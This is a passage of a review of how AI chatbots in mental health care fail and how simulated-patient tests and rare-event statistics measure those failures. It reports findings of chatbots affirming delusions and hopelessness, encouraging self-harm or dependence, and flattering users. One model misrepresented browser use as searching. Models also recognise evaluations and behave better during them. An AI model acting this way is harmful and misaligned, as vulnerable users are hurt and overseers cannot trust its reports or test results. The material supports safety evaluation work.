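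Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied how people react by collecting 307,717 posts from five Reddit communities. A language model picked out 86,551 that might describe an ending or disruption, and the researchers read about 800. People who had named their companion and described it as a partner tended to express the most grief. Those who thought the loss was reversible often got stuck trying to undo it. One user kept loading old conversations into the system, watched the companion fail again each time, and called this an addiction. People who saw the loss as final were more likely to reflect and move on. This pattern is tentative because the paper's summary table lists repeated attempts at a fix for them too.

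If it is right, a brief return like GPT-4o's has a drawback. The extra six months gave people time to prepare for losing the model, but may also have led them to believe that enough protest would bring it back.

Purpose-built systems also close, as Woebot Health's therapy app did at the end of June 2025. Much less is known about how such closures affect patients because, as *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) notes, the few existing studies of losing an AI companion have mainly concerned companion apps and social robots. A patient halfway through a course of exercises for depression loses the treatment even if they don't grieve for the software.

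Nearly all this evidence shows distress, and it comes from people who chose to post about it. A withdrawal date is an unusually good opportunity to look for serious harm, because everyone loses the model on the same day, regardless of how ill they are. Suppose that 100,000 heavy users would normally have a total of 10 hospital admissions for self-harm a week. If there were 20 in the week after the withdrawal, chance alone would produce a number that high only about once in 300 such weeks. A company could check for such a rise by linking its account records to hospital data, with users' consent. It should also follow them for several months, because they might improve after a bad first week.

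### Planning the end

Poonsiriwong and colleagues write that no major companion platform has designed a deliberate ending, so most users get an abrupt silence or a corporate announcement. They propose companions with a limited lifespan, disclosed from the start, and a final phase that helps users apply what they have practised to relationships with people. Users who chose the ending themselves seemed to find more closure, which suggests that people should have some control over the date. No trial has yet shown that any of this reduces harm.

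When a service closes, users export chat logs, write descriptions of the companion's character and load both into another service. This may comfort a lonely person, but for someone with delusions it could carry the delusion into the new system, much as the pasted ritual text did between conversations in Moore and colleagues' logs. A therapist who retires arranges for another clinician to take over. The maker of a care app could do something similar by giving several weeks' notice, sending a short summary to the user's doctor, and personally contacting anyone who had recently been in crisis. This would be harder for makers of general-purpose assistants, because they often don't know which users are in a care relationship.

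### When stopping is the safer choice

A company should still withdraw a harmful system, but doing so does not remove its duty to replace the service. Tessa was giving dieting advice to people prone to eating disorders, and taking it down was clearly right. However, the charity was closing its human-staffed helpline at the same time, so the people it served lost both.

Grief over GPT-4o does not show that OpenAI was wrong to retire it. Carrier's mother alleges that the company rushed the model to market without proper testing. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional closeness can lead its users to fight its removal, which would make their attachment a safety concern. If so, the strength of a protest is a poor guide to whether a model was good for people, since users it was harming might also defend it.

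Whether refusal is safer depends on what the system would otherwise have written. When users in Moore and colleagues' logs expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbots sometimes encouraged them, and even a cold refusal would have been better. More often, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help, and replacing those replies with a scripted refusal might have made things worse. Most of the clinicians Tang and colleagues interviewed supported referring people to human care because they considered a model's replies too unpredictable in a crisis. That is a good reason for an unreliable model to refuse, but it becomes weaker as the model improves.

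When a user has delusions, ending the conversation can be both necessary and dangerous. It should help to break the loop that Mehta and colleagues described. But some of the Reddit users believed that their companion was still intact behind the company's restrictions and tried to rescue it. Jonathan Gavalas, according to his father's lawsuit, believed that he had to free a sentient AI wife. A person with that belief could take a sudden shutdown as proof that she was a prisoner, which is a strong reason to involve a relative or clinician before the chatbot stops responding.

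A chatbot can often refuse a request and continue the conversation. When Bowen Wan asked about taking less of her epilepsy medication, ChatGPT could have declined to plan it, asked how the drug was affecting her speech, and helped her write to her neurologist. Continuing the conversation gives the user a next step, but it also creates more chances for the chatbot to give in. If the 158 occasions on which Wan raised concerns had been independent tests, an assistant with a 99% chance of holding firm on each would have had only a 20% chance of holding firm on all of them.

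## Testing with simulated patients

Developers can have another language model play a patient to test, before release, whether an assistant would hold firm through 158 exchanges about stopping epilepsy medication. The simulated patient can make the same request hundreds of times overnight, and no real patient is at risk from a bad reply. How much this reveals about real users depends on whether the simulated patient behaves like a real one and whether the assistant's replies are graded correctly.

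### From a profile to a grade

A test begins with a written profile of an invented patient. It might describe Martin, who is 44, sleeps badly, half suspects his colleagues of reading his email and has a wife who thinks he is imagining it. It would also include what he wants from the chatbot, such as hearing that he is right, and how openly he talks. A language model receives the profile and instructions to write as Martin. It writes his first message, the chatbot under test replies, and the conversation continues until it reaches a set number of turns or the simulated Martin leaves. Unlike a fixed script, a simulated patient can react to the replies, so if the chatbot suggests asking the IT department, Martin can answer that IT is involved too.

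An LLM judge then grades the transcript against written criteria. Finally, clinicians independently grade a sample of the same transcripts so the testers can check whether the judge's grades are believable.

VERA-MH, a test that anyone can download, applies this procedure to suicide risk. Spring Health, a US mental health company, helped develop it. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) lists psychosis and harm to others as possible later subjects. The current version, which Belli, Bentley and colleagues describe in *VERA-MH* (2026), has 100 profiles. Ninety have a low, medium or high risk of suicide, and the other 10 have none and are included to catch false alarms. Each profile has two conversations of up to 30 turns.

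The judge grades five areas: whether the chatbot notices possible risk, asks about it, guides the user to human help, is supportive, and is honest about the limits of AI. It answers up to 35 questions, mostly yes or no, one at a time. Within each area, the questions about the most dangerous behaviour come first, and the first "yes" determines the grade. An earlier version gave the judge all the criteria at once, and the developers could not tell why it had chosen a grade. The separate questions let them see which behaviour to fix.

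This grading method suits severe failures because one terrible reply earns the worst grade, however good the others are. But the test treats every conversation as independent, so it would not detect a failure that depends on stored memory. It also scores only the chatbot's text, so software that alerts a human gets no credit for doing so.

### Risk that builds over turns

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared nine general-purpose models using a test called SIM-VAIL. Its 30 user profiles combine five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and a strong fear of abandonment) with six things a user might want, such as agreement with a distorted belief or help with a risky plan. Each profile had three conversations of up to ten turns with each model, for a total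 of 810 conversations. The model playing the user was told to stay in character while trying to draw out a failure. An LLM judge scored the chatbot's behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. Scores were worst for the psychosis and mania profiles and best for obsessive-compulsive disorder. They also rose during the conversations, most steeply for mania and psychosis. But individual conversations followed different patterns. Some stayed safe, some worsened gradually, some went wrong almost at once and stayed that way, and some recovered.

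Part of the rise may come from the test itself. A simulated user told to find a failure will press harder when gentle attempts don't work, so the later turns are more difficult. But *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) found similar evidence with much easier patients. Twelve models acted as therapist to 50 simulated patients, who tended to accept whatever the therapist suggested, and an LLM judge graded the quality of therapy from 1 to 6. Every model averaged below 4, with Gemini 2.5 Pro the best at 3.83. Scores fell when the researchers doubled the length from about ten turns to twenty, and they were up to 5% lower for patients with severe symptoms. Longer conversations therefore seem to be harder for these models even when the simulated patient isn't trying to make them fail.

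MindEval tests for mediocre therapy more than for severe failure. The researchers left out imminent self-harm and other emergencies because the models either responded safely every time or refused to take part. MindEval also ranks only models, so readers can't judge how bad a score of 3.83 is by comparing it with a human therapist's.

Weilnhammer and colleagues also tested whether correcting one bad reply makes the rest of a conversation safer. In about 500 conversations, they replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The later replies were safer for at least five turns, but only by about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale. A filter that corrects single replies would therefore help, but most of the problem would remain.

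The same researchers warn that reducing one kind of harm may increase another. For example, a chatbot made warmer to avoid coldness or stigma may also make users more dependent on it. Their statistical analysis did separate relational harms, such as dependence and endless reassurance, from overt ones, such as stigma and endorsing harm to others, but this pattern accounted for only 8.5% of the variation in scores. Another 62.4% came from the harms rising and falling together, so a safer model was usually safer in most respects. The trade-off is plausible, and developers should check for it after any change in tone, but SIM-VAIL did not test whether making a chatbot warmer increases dependence.

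### Crises that users only hint at

*TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) first tested three mental health chatbots, built on small, freely available models, with 50 direct statements about suicide. The chatbots responded with crisis resources in 85% to 92% of cases. The researchers count this as a pass, although at 85% about one direct statement in seven got no crisis resources.

They then had a simulated patient disclose suicidal thoughts indirectly over several turns, for example by wondering whether anyone would notice if they were gone. All three chatbots missed crises of this kind. The most common failure was a series of sympathetic replies, each acceptable alone, that agreed with the patient's hopelessness and never suggested another perspective or anything the patient could do. By the twelfth to fifteenth turn, the patient expressed deeper despair than at the start.

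The software found these failures by trying different sequences of moves by the simulated patient. At each turn the patient could make one of six moves, such as expressing more distress, asking for validation, resisting advice or revealing a crisis. When a sequence led to trouble, the software tried more variations on it. It found 67 distinct paths to failure, including 15 missed or mishandled crises. Some of these are probably false alarms, because on a separate set of labelled examples, human raters judged that about 18% of the crisis failures flagged by the detection software were not failures.

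Human testers found a similar weakness in larger models. For *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), staff of the US children's media organisation Common Sense Media and psychiatrists from Stanford University tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. They posed as teenagers with conditions such as eating disorders, mania and psychosis, and used teen accounts except on Claude, which does not admit minors. The chatbots usually responded well to a single clear statement, but in longer conversations they overlooked signs of illness spread over several messages, which the testers call "breadcrumbs". They often offered physical or lifestyle explanations for psychiatric emergencies.

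The psychiatrists based the scenarios on patients they had treated, and they tested the consumer products, including any safety software the companies had added. Most of the simulated-patient tests, like Nepal and colleagues' scripted conversations, used developer interfaces. Common Sense Media's result therefore makes it less likely that missed hints are an artefact of simulation. But the testers were adults imitating teenagers, and they did not measure what happens to teenagers who use these products.

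### Time to the first breach

Two chatbots that both fail in nine conversations out of ten may fail at different points, one in the second turn and the other in the fifteenth. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) recorded the turn at which a chatbot first breached a boundary. Breaches included guaranteeing that the user would be fine, taking on the role of a therapist, presenting itself as the user's main support, confirming a harmful belief and condoning self-harm. Fifty simulated patients talked to each of three models for up to 20 turns, and each conversation ended at the first breach.

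In one version of the test, the patients followed a planned escalation whatever the chatbot wrote. The models breached a boundary in 87.3% of these conversations, on average at turn 9.21. In the other version, the patients looked for weak points in each reply and pressed on them. The breach rate was almost the same, at 88%, but the average breach came at turn 4.64. The main effect of a determined user was therefore an earlier breach, which the percentages alone would not have shown.

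These averages leave out conversations that never had a breach, which can make a safer model look worse. In the planned version, Grok 3 had the earliest average breach but also the fewest breaches. The last column below counts each conversation without a breach as 20 turns:

| Model | Conversations with a breach | Average turn, breached conversations only | Average turn, all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
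| DeepSeek-Chat | 49 of 50 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43 of 50 | 9.8 | 11.2 |
| Grok 3 | 39 of 50 | 8.7 | 11.2 |

Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have equal results. Even this average is too low, because a conversation that was still safe at turn 20 might have stayed safe for much longer.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they study how long patients live after a diagnosis, because some patients are still alive when the study ends and others drop out. Their solution, survival analysis, also works for conversations. At each turn, divide the number of new breaches by the number of conversations still going without one. The result is the hazard, the risk of a first breach at that turn. Suppose that testers start 100 conversations and some simulated users leave early:

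| Turn | Conversations still without a breach | New breaches | Hazard | Users who then leave | Share expected to have no breach so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 5% | 15 | 95% |
| 2 | 80 | 8 | 10% | 12 | 86% |
| 3 | 60 | 9 | 15% | 11 | 73% |
| 4 | 40 | 8 | 20% | 0 | 58% |

The last column multiplies the chances of getting through each turn:

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.58

The hazard doubles between turns 2 and 4 because the number of new breaches barely changes after the second turn while fewer conversations remain. Of the 100 conversations, 30 had a breach. If nobody had left early, the expected number would have been 42.

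This calculation assumes that users who leave would have faced the same risk as those who stay, which is wrong if people leave because the replies are getting worse. In VERA-MH, for example, the simulated users have instructions to stop when they no longer expect anything useful, and many stop in apparent frustration.

The hazard could fall even if a chatbot doesn't become safer as it goes on, because the patients most likely to provoke a breach drop out of the count early. Time to first breach also doesn't show whether a chatbot recovers, which matters because Mehta and colleagues found that chatbots' own delusional replies keep a delusion going.

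Most breaches in this test were not severe failures. About half were promises of certainty, such as telling the user they would definitely be fine. For someone with panic attacks, such a promise can feed a habit of seeking reassurance, but it rarely puts anyone in danger. The same promise about Ruth's sudden weight gain could have kept her from calling the clinic.

### Why a search cannot give a rate

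When a search finds a dangerous reply, it proves that the chatbot can produce one. But the number of failures found also depends on the search method, so it doesn't by itself measure how dangerous the chatbot is. Chandra, Navneet and Zhang compared their search with three simpler ones, using the same chatbots and computing budget. Choosing moves at random found 29 distinct failures, two intermediate methods found 34 and 41, and the full search found 67.

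A search can also make a very unlikely failure likely to appear in testing. If a chatbot fails in one out of 1,000 versions of a conversation, a real user who has that conversation once has a 0.1% chance of encountering a failure, while a search that tries 1,000 independent versions has a 63% chance of finding at least one.

The failure rate in a test also depends on the mix of simulated patients. Suppose a test uses ten profiles equally often, and a chatbot fails in half of its conversations with a patient in the early stages of mania but never with the other nine. Its failure rate in the test is 5%. If only one real user in 1,000 resembles the manic patient, the rate among real users is 0.05%, a hundred times lower. That would still mean 500 failures if a million users had one conversation each. To calculate the real rate, the developer needs to know how common each kind of user is and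 how often the chatbot fails with users who are not trying to make it fail.

Cheng and colleagues say their figures do not estimate risk in the real population. A breach rate of 87% does not mean that 87% of people who talk to Grok or Gemini about their feelings will receive a harmful reply. These tests are more useful for comparing two versions of a chatbot under the same pressure, or for showing a developer what to fix.

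### Does the simulated patient resemble a real one?

Evidence on realism is mixed. The doctors who reviewed SIM-VAIL gave the simulated users' messages an average of 4.15 out of 5 for realism and called only 1% clearly artificial. But they saw one message and its reply at a time, and a message can sound human even if the whole conversation does not. The clinicians who read entire VERA-MH conversations gave mixed ratings (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*). The psychologists who worked on MindEval found that the simulated patients shared too much and agreed too quickly, and that some were caricatures of their profiles.

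Simulated patients who are too agreeable make a chatbot look safer than it is. *DIAL* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated patients with real users of Ash, a chatbot made by Slingshot, which employs most of the researchers. General-purpose models given only a written prompt produced patients who were too ready to agree and to talk about changing their lives. These patients seldom argued with the chatbot and were almost never rude to it, so the chatbots made fewer mistakes with them than with real people.

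The researchers then trained a simulator on up to 160,000 sessions from users who had agreed to the use of their data. This made its behaviour more realistic, but its language became repetitive. To correct that, they trained a detector to tell simulated sessions from real ones. They identified the messages that were most clearly simulated, generated eight alternatives to each, and trained the simulator to prefer the most convincing. Then they trained a new detector on the improved simulator and repeated the process.

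After three rounds, four members of the team could pick the real session from a pair only 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Longer simulated conversations were easier to detect. For the simulator from the second round, the detection program was right 54% of the time after one message, 67% after five and 76% after ten. Simulated patients are therefore least realistic in long conversations, where drift is most likely to appear.

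Most of these tests also stop after a single session. The simulator in *DIAL* receives summaries of a user's previous sessions, and Min and colleagues simulated 60 sessions per persona, but the other tests use patients who have no history with the AI. In those tests, Martin's stored note about his colleagues would never be used.

### Does the judge agree with clinicians?

For VERA-MH, Bentley and colleagues had three clinicians grade each of 90 simulated conversations. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance:

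alpha = 1 − (actual disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The clinicians' agreement with one another, corrected for chance, was 0.77. If chance alone would produce disagreement on 60% of grades, this means they disagreed on about 14%. The LLM judge's agreement with the clinicians' majority grade was 0.81.

This is a good result, but the clinicians and the judge used the same detailed form, and all six clinicians worked for Spring Health and had trained together on it. High agreement shows that graders apply the criteria consistently, but the criteria could still be wrong, since all the graders would miss a danger that the form omits. The study also tested an earlier version with ten profiles, and the researchers call for outside validation of later versions.

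Agreement was much weaker when the criteria left more room for judgment. In SIM-VAIL, 27 doctors rated how concerning individual replies were. The correlation was 0.41 between two doctors and 0.49 between a doctor and the judge. The judge therefore agreed with the doctors about as well as they agreed with each other, but neither level of agreement was high. Only ten of the doctors gave a specialty, and none of those ten was a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist on the research team rated a third of the full conversations and agreed with the judge more closely than the doctors did.

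The four psychologists who graded MindEval conversations agreed even less. Any two of them ranked a pair of conversations in the same order about 56% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The judge agreed with the psychologists about as often as they agreed with each other. When experts differ this much, small differences between models' scores mean little.

LLM judges may also favour their own output. In SIM-VAIL, judges gave replies from their own model lower concern scores than other judges did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.02 when Claude models were the judges and Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users. With GPT-5 in both roles, its score rose to 1.9. That is still below GPT-5's original score of 3.02, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 was probably the safest of the nine models, but by an uncertain margin.

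The choice of judge also determines which kinds of errors occur. In 100 real Ash sessions, one human reviewer found 49 flaws in the chatbot's behaviour. GPT-5 found 42 of them but flagged 51 others that the reviewer rejected. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made only 16 such false alarms but missed 21 of the 49 flaws. For severe failures, GPT-5's errors are preferable because people can check and discard false alarms. The flaws GPT-5 missed tended to be gradual, such as a conversation slowly going in circles, which is a problem for developers who use an LLM judge to detect drift.

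### Do test scores predict failures in use?

The most direct evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues, who compared how often 14 versions of a chatbot made mistakes with simulated users and with real ones. The correlation was 0.82 for the best simulator and 0.48 when a prompted GPT-4o played the users. Because only 14 versions were tested, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.82 correlation runs from about 0.51 to 0.94. The simulator is therefore useful for ranking chatbots, but it may be much less accurate than 0.82 suggests.

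They also checked whether an earlier version of the simulator could have predicted the outcome of a real experiment. Slingshot had retrained three models to make fewer mistakes, then tried the old and new versions on real users. The table gives the share of chatbot messages with a mistake:

| Model based on | Simulated users, old → new | Real users, old → new |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 2.65% → 3.25% | 2.71% → 3.56% |
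| Llama | 2.42% → 2.87% | 2.32% → 2.64% |
| GPT | 1.78% → 2.13% | 1.54% → 1.42% |

Slingshot would have concluded from the simulation that the retraining had backfired, and for the Qwen model it clearly had. Zhu and colleagues say the results point the same way for all three models, but the GPT model made slightly fewer mistakes with real users after retraining. The changes in the GPT and Llama models were not statistically significant, so the experiment confirmed the simulation's prediction only for Qwen.

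These mistakes were mostly everyday ones, such as an unsympathetic reply, and occurred in about 2% or 3% of messages. A simulator can predict them well and still miss a severe failure that occurs in one conversation out of 10,000. Checking whether it predicts such rare failures would take a large set of real conversations, such as the Ash audit, in which researchers can compare benchmarks with actual use. None of the simulated-patient tests has yet shown that a better score leads to fewer hospital admissions or deaths.

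A score also applies only to the version tested, and the models change faster than the studies appear:

| Test | Models |
|---|---|
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Grok 3 and 4, Llama 3.1 70B |
| Cheng and colleagues | DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 |
| Pombal and colleagues | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, nine open models including GLM-4.6 |
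| Chandra, Navneet and Zhang | MentalLaMA-13B, Mental Health Mistral-7B, ChatCounselor |
| Common Sense Media | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 |
| Bentley and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
| Belli and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Grok 4 |

By October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek had all released successors to the models listed here. In SIM-VAIL, newer versions generally behaved better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. This trend may not hold for every kind of failure, since Nepal and colleagues found that newer models gave up sooner when a suicidal user declined help.

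Developers can also improve a chatbot's score without making it much safer. Spring Health reports that its own chatbot scored 82 out of 100 on VERA-MH, better than general-purpose chatbots, after the company changed how the chatbot supports users until they reach human help. The change may well have been a real improvement, but the company helped write the test, and any developer can download the profiles and criteria and adjust a chatbot until it does well on them. Results would be more convincing if outside clinicians wrote new profiles and kept them from the developer until the chatbot was finished.

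## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

A chatbot can do well with every simulated patient and still fail severely in one reply out of 100,000. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 300,000 test replies without a failure to show directly that the rate is no higher than that, and would have to repeat the test after every change to the model. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate rare failure rates from far fewer replies.

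### The same prompt, a thousand times

A prompt is the text a language model receives, including the user's latest message and any earlier conversation in the context window. The model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. An unlikely early choice can lead to a completely different reply, so the same prompt can get a thousand safe replies and then a dangerous one, even though the model has not changed.

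A prompt's failure probability, p, is the share of replies that would be failures if the model answered that prompt a very large number of times. Suppose p is 1 in 5,000 for Ruth's message about her tight shoes and sudden weight gain. A tester who sent the message 1,000 times would have an 82% chance of seeing only good replies. If 10,000 patients sent it, about two would get the soup recipe.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small, freely available models 313 harmful requests, such as one for help writing a deceptive email. Llama-3.1-8B's most predictable reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when it generated 10,000 random replies to each request, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

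An LLM judge graded these replies, and there were so many that even rare grading errors could distort the results. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, it would mark 63% of the requests as having a harmful reply even if the model never produced one. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that the judge made such errors less often than that, at least on Olmo's replies.

The probability of failure also depends heavily on wording. The researchers had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to trick the target. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama's estimated failure probability was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. A precise estimate for one version of Ruth's message would therefore be a poor guide to how often the model fails when other patients describe the same symptoms.

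### Forecasting the riskiest prompt

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the differences between prompts to predict failures that a test is too small to contain. The developer first estimates p for each prompt in a test set, then converts it to a score, using natural logarithms:

s = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and spreads out the small probabilities. A p of 0.01% has a score of −2.22, a p of 1% has −1.53, and a p of 50% has 0.37. Let S(s) be the share of prompts that score above s. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict the height of rare floods, gives some reason to expect a straight line among the highest scores:

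log S(s) = a·s + b

The developer fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. About one prompt in n scores above the level where S(s) = 1/n, so this level is a forecast for the riskiest of n prompts. Substituting 1/n into the line and solving for s gives:

s(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The paper prints this last formula with a minus sign before b, which does not follow from the line above it.

Suppose that a developer tests 1,000 messages about new symptoms and finds a = −4 and b = −13. For n = 1,000, log n is 6.91, so s is −(6.91 − 13)/(−4) = −1.52. Converting back with p = e^(−e^(−s)) gives about 1%. The same steps for larger numbers of prompts give:

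| Number of prompts | Score of the riskiest | Its failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.52 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | −0.95 | 7.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.37 | 23% |

If the chatbot answered each of the 1,000 test messages once, it would have a 99% chance of answering even the riskiest one safely. But among 100,000 users, one would send a message that the chatbot answers unsafely nearly a quarter of the time.

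Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method mainly on requests for instructions about dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

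Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate, instead of the probability of any harmful reply. In a smaller experiment with complete replies, the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. The method may therefore work better on realistic failures than it did in the main tests. However, the researchers never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test set.

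The total risk also depends on prompts other than the riskiest one. If a million prompts each have a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, no single prompt looks alarming, but the expected number of failures is ten. Jones and colleagues therefore use the fitted line to forecast the chance of at least one failure across all the prompts.

A more serious problem is that the test set may not contain the most dangerous kind of user. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic and tried to predict the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. Suppose that one message in 10,000 comes from someone in the early stages of mania. A random test set of 1,000 messages has a 90% chance of containing no such messages, in which case the line would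 be fitted only to other people's messages. A million messages in use would include about 100 from people in early mania.

Better statistics cannot solve this problem if common messages contain no information about rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum retrain the model so that its worst cases follow the forecast line more closely. In a password game and a simple grid world, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. For a care system, recruiting test users with a history of mania would probably be easier than retraining.

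### Sampling from a model that fails more often

The straight-line forecast needs a value of p for each prompt, and measuring a small p by brute force is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They draw replies from a proposal model, a variant of the target model that fails more often, and then correct for the difference. Let t(x) be the probability that the target writes reply x, let q(x) be the probability that the proposal writes it, and let h(x) be 1 if the reply is a failure and 0 if not. Then:

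p = sum of t(x) × h(x) over all replies = sum of q(x) × [t(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

The second sum is the average of [t(x)/q(x)] × h(x) over replies drawn from the proposal. Suppose the target produces one particular bad reply 1 time in 10,000 and the proposal produces it 1 time in 5. Out of 500 replies from the proposal, about 100 will be bad. Each gets a weight of (1/10,000) ÷ (1/5) = 1/2,000, so the estimate is 100 × (1/2,000) ÷ 500, which is 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 replies from the target would have a 95% chance of containing no failures.

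The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. The brute-force check is weak at that level, because 10,000 replies would contain only about one failure. The researchers also tested the method on sycophancy, the failure most relevant to care, using 20 harmless but leading questions. It reduced the number of samples needed by more for sycophancy than for invented facts, because sycophantic replies were rarer.

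The formula is correct on average, but a single estimate can be badly wrong if the proposal fails in different ways from the target. If the target's rare failures include encouraging someone to stop their medication and the proposal almost never does this, most samples will miss it and give an estimate that is too low. The method also requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so outside researchers could not use it on ChatGPT without OpenAI's help.

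Other 2026 studies have extended the range, mostly with failures that are easy to define. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimated rates down to about 1 in 100,000 from about 1,000 graded samples, and 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. They looked for security mistakes in computer code generated from a fixed prompt, which a program can check by applying the same rule every time, but no comparable rule can decide whether sympathy has turned into agreement with a delusion. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, developed a related method and, according to Angell and colleagues, tested it mainly on the readability of text from a model trained on simple stories.

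### Models that outsiders cannot open

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only a model's replies. Their method, RareTrap, divides one very rare event into several fairly common steps. In a test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the event was a runaway response of at least 20,000 tokens. The software sent 1,000 random prompts and kept the 10% with the longest responses, all of at least 878 tokens. It then generated variations on those prompts that still passed 878 tokens, and again kept the top 10%. After three such steps, 33.5% of responses reached 20,000 tokens:

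0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

This took 3,700 responses. Random prompts would have produced about one runaway response in that number, too few for a useful estimate.

RareTrap works because length varies by degree, so the software can use an 8,000-token response to guide its search for a 20,000-token one. Searching for severe failures in care would require a similar scale. The ten-point concern score that Weilnhammer and colleagues used might work, but only if replies with middling scores resemble the worst ones. A polite answer that misses one symptom of heart failure may get a low score until it leads someone to stay home instead of seeking care.

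The prompts were also artificial strings of tokens, and Eshra and colleagues warn that their results are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use. Changing how the software generated the prompts changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses real conversations instead of artificial prompts to forecast a model's misbehaviour. The company takes a recent ChatGPT conversation, removes everything after one of the user's messages, and has an unreleased model write the next reply. A language model then grades the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same grader checks the new model's real replies, so the company can compare the forecast with the outcome. The study covered about 1.3 million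 conversations from four versions of GPT-5.

Real conversations also make it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave better than usual. GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of both real and simulated conversations as tests, but nearly 100% of the traditional evaluations, most of which involved coding, exam questions or scenarios designed to reveal deception.

The forecasts were good overall, with a median error of a factor of 1.5 (OpenAI, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, 2026). When the rate of a type of prohibited content changed by at least half between versions, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, in the predicted rate of using a web browser as a calculator while claiming to search.

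The results were less impressive for the three categories closest to care. The table gives the number of failures per 100,000 replies:

| Failure | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging harmful emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

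In all three categories, OpenAI would have made a better forecast by assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2. The forecast for emotional dependence was about a third of the actual rate. Such an underestimate could lead a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

A rate of 5.2 per 100,000 would mean that 52,000 of every billion replies reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. The true number could be higher or lower, because the same grader produced both the forecast and the outcome. If it regularly mistook harmless replies for harmful ones, the two figures could agree closely and both be too high. The sample also excluded Temporary Chats and anyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, and people may be more likely to choose those settings when they discuss suicide.

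OpenAI says the simulation cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure in one reply per million is below that limit but would still happen 1,000 times in a billion replies. A new kind of failure has to be more common before an audit can reliably find it. Williams and colleagues put that threshold at about 1 in 35,000, assuming their audit notices every new type that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. They note that a catastrophe occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

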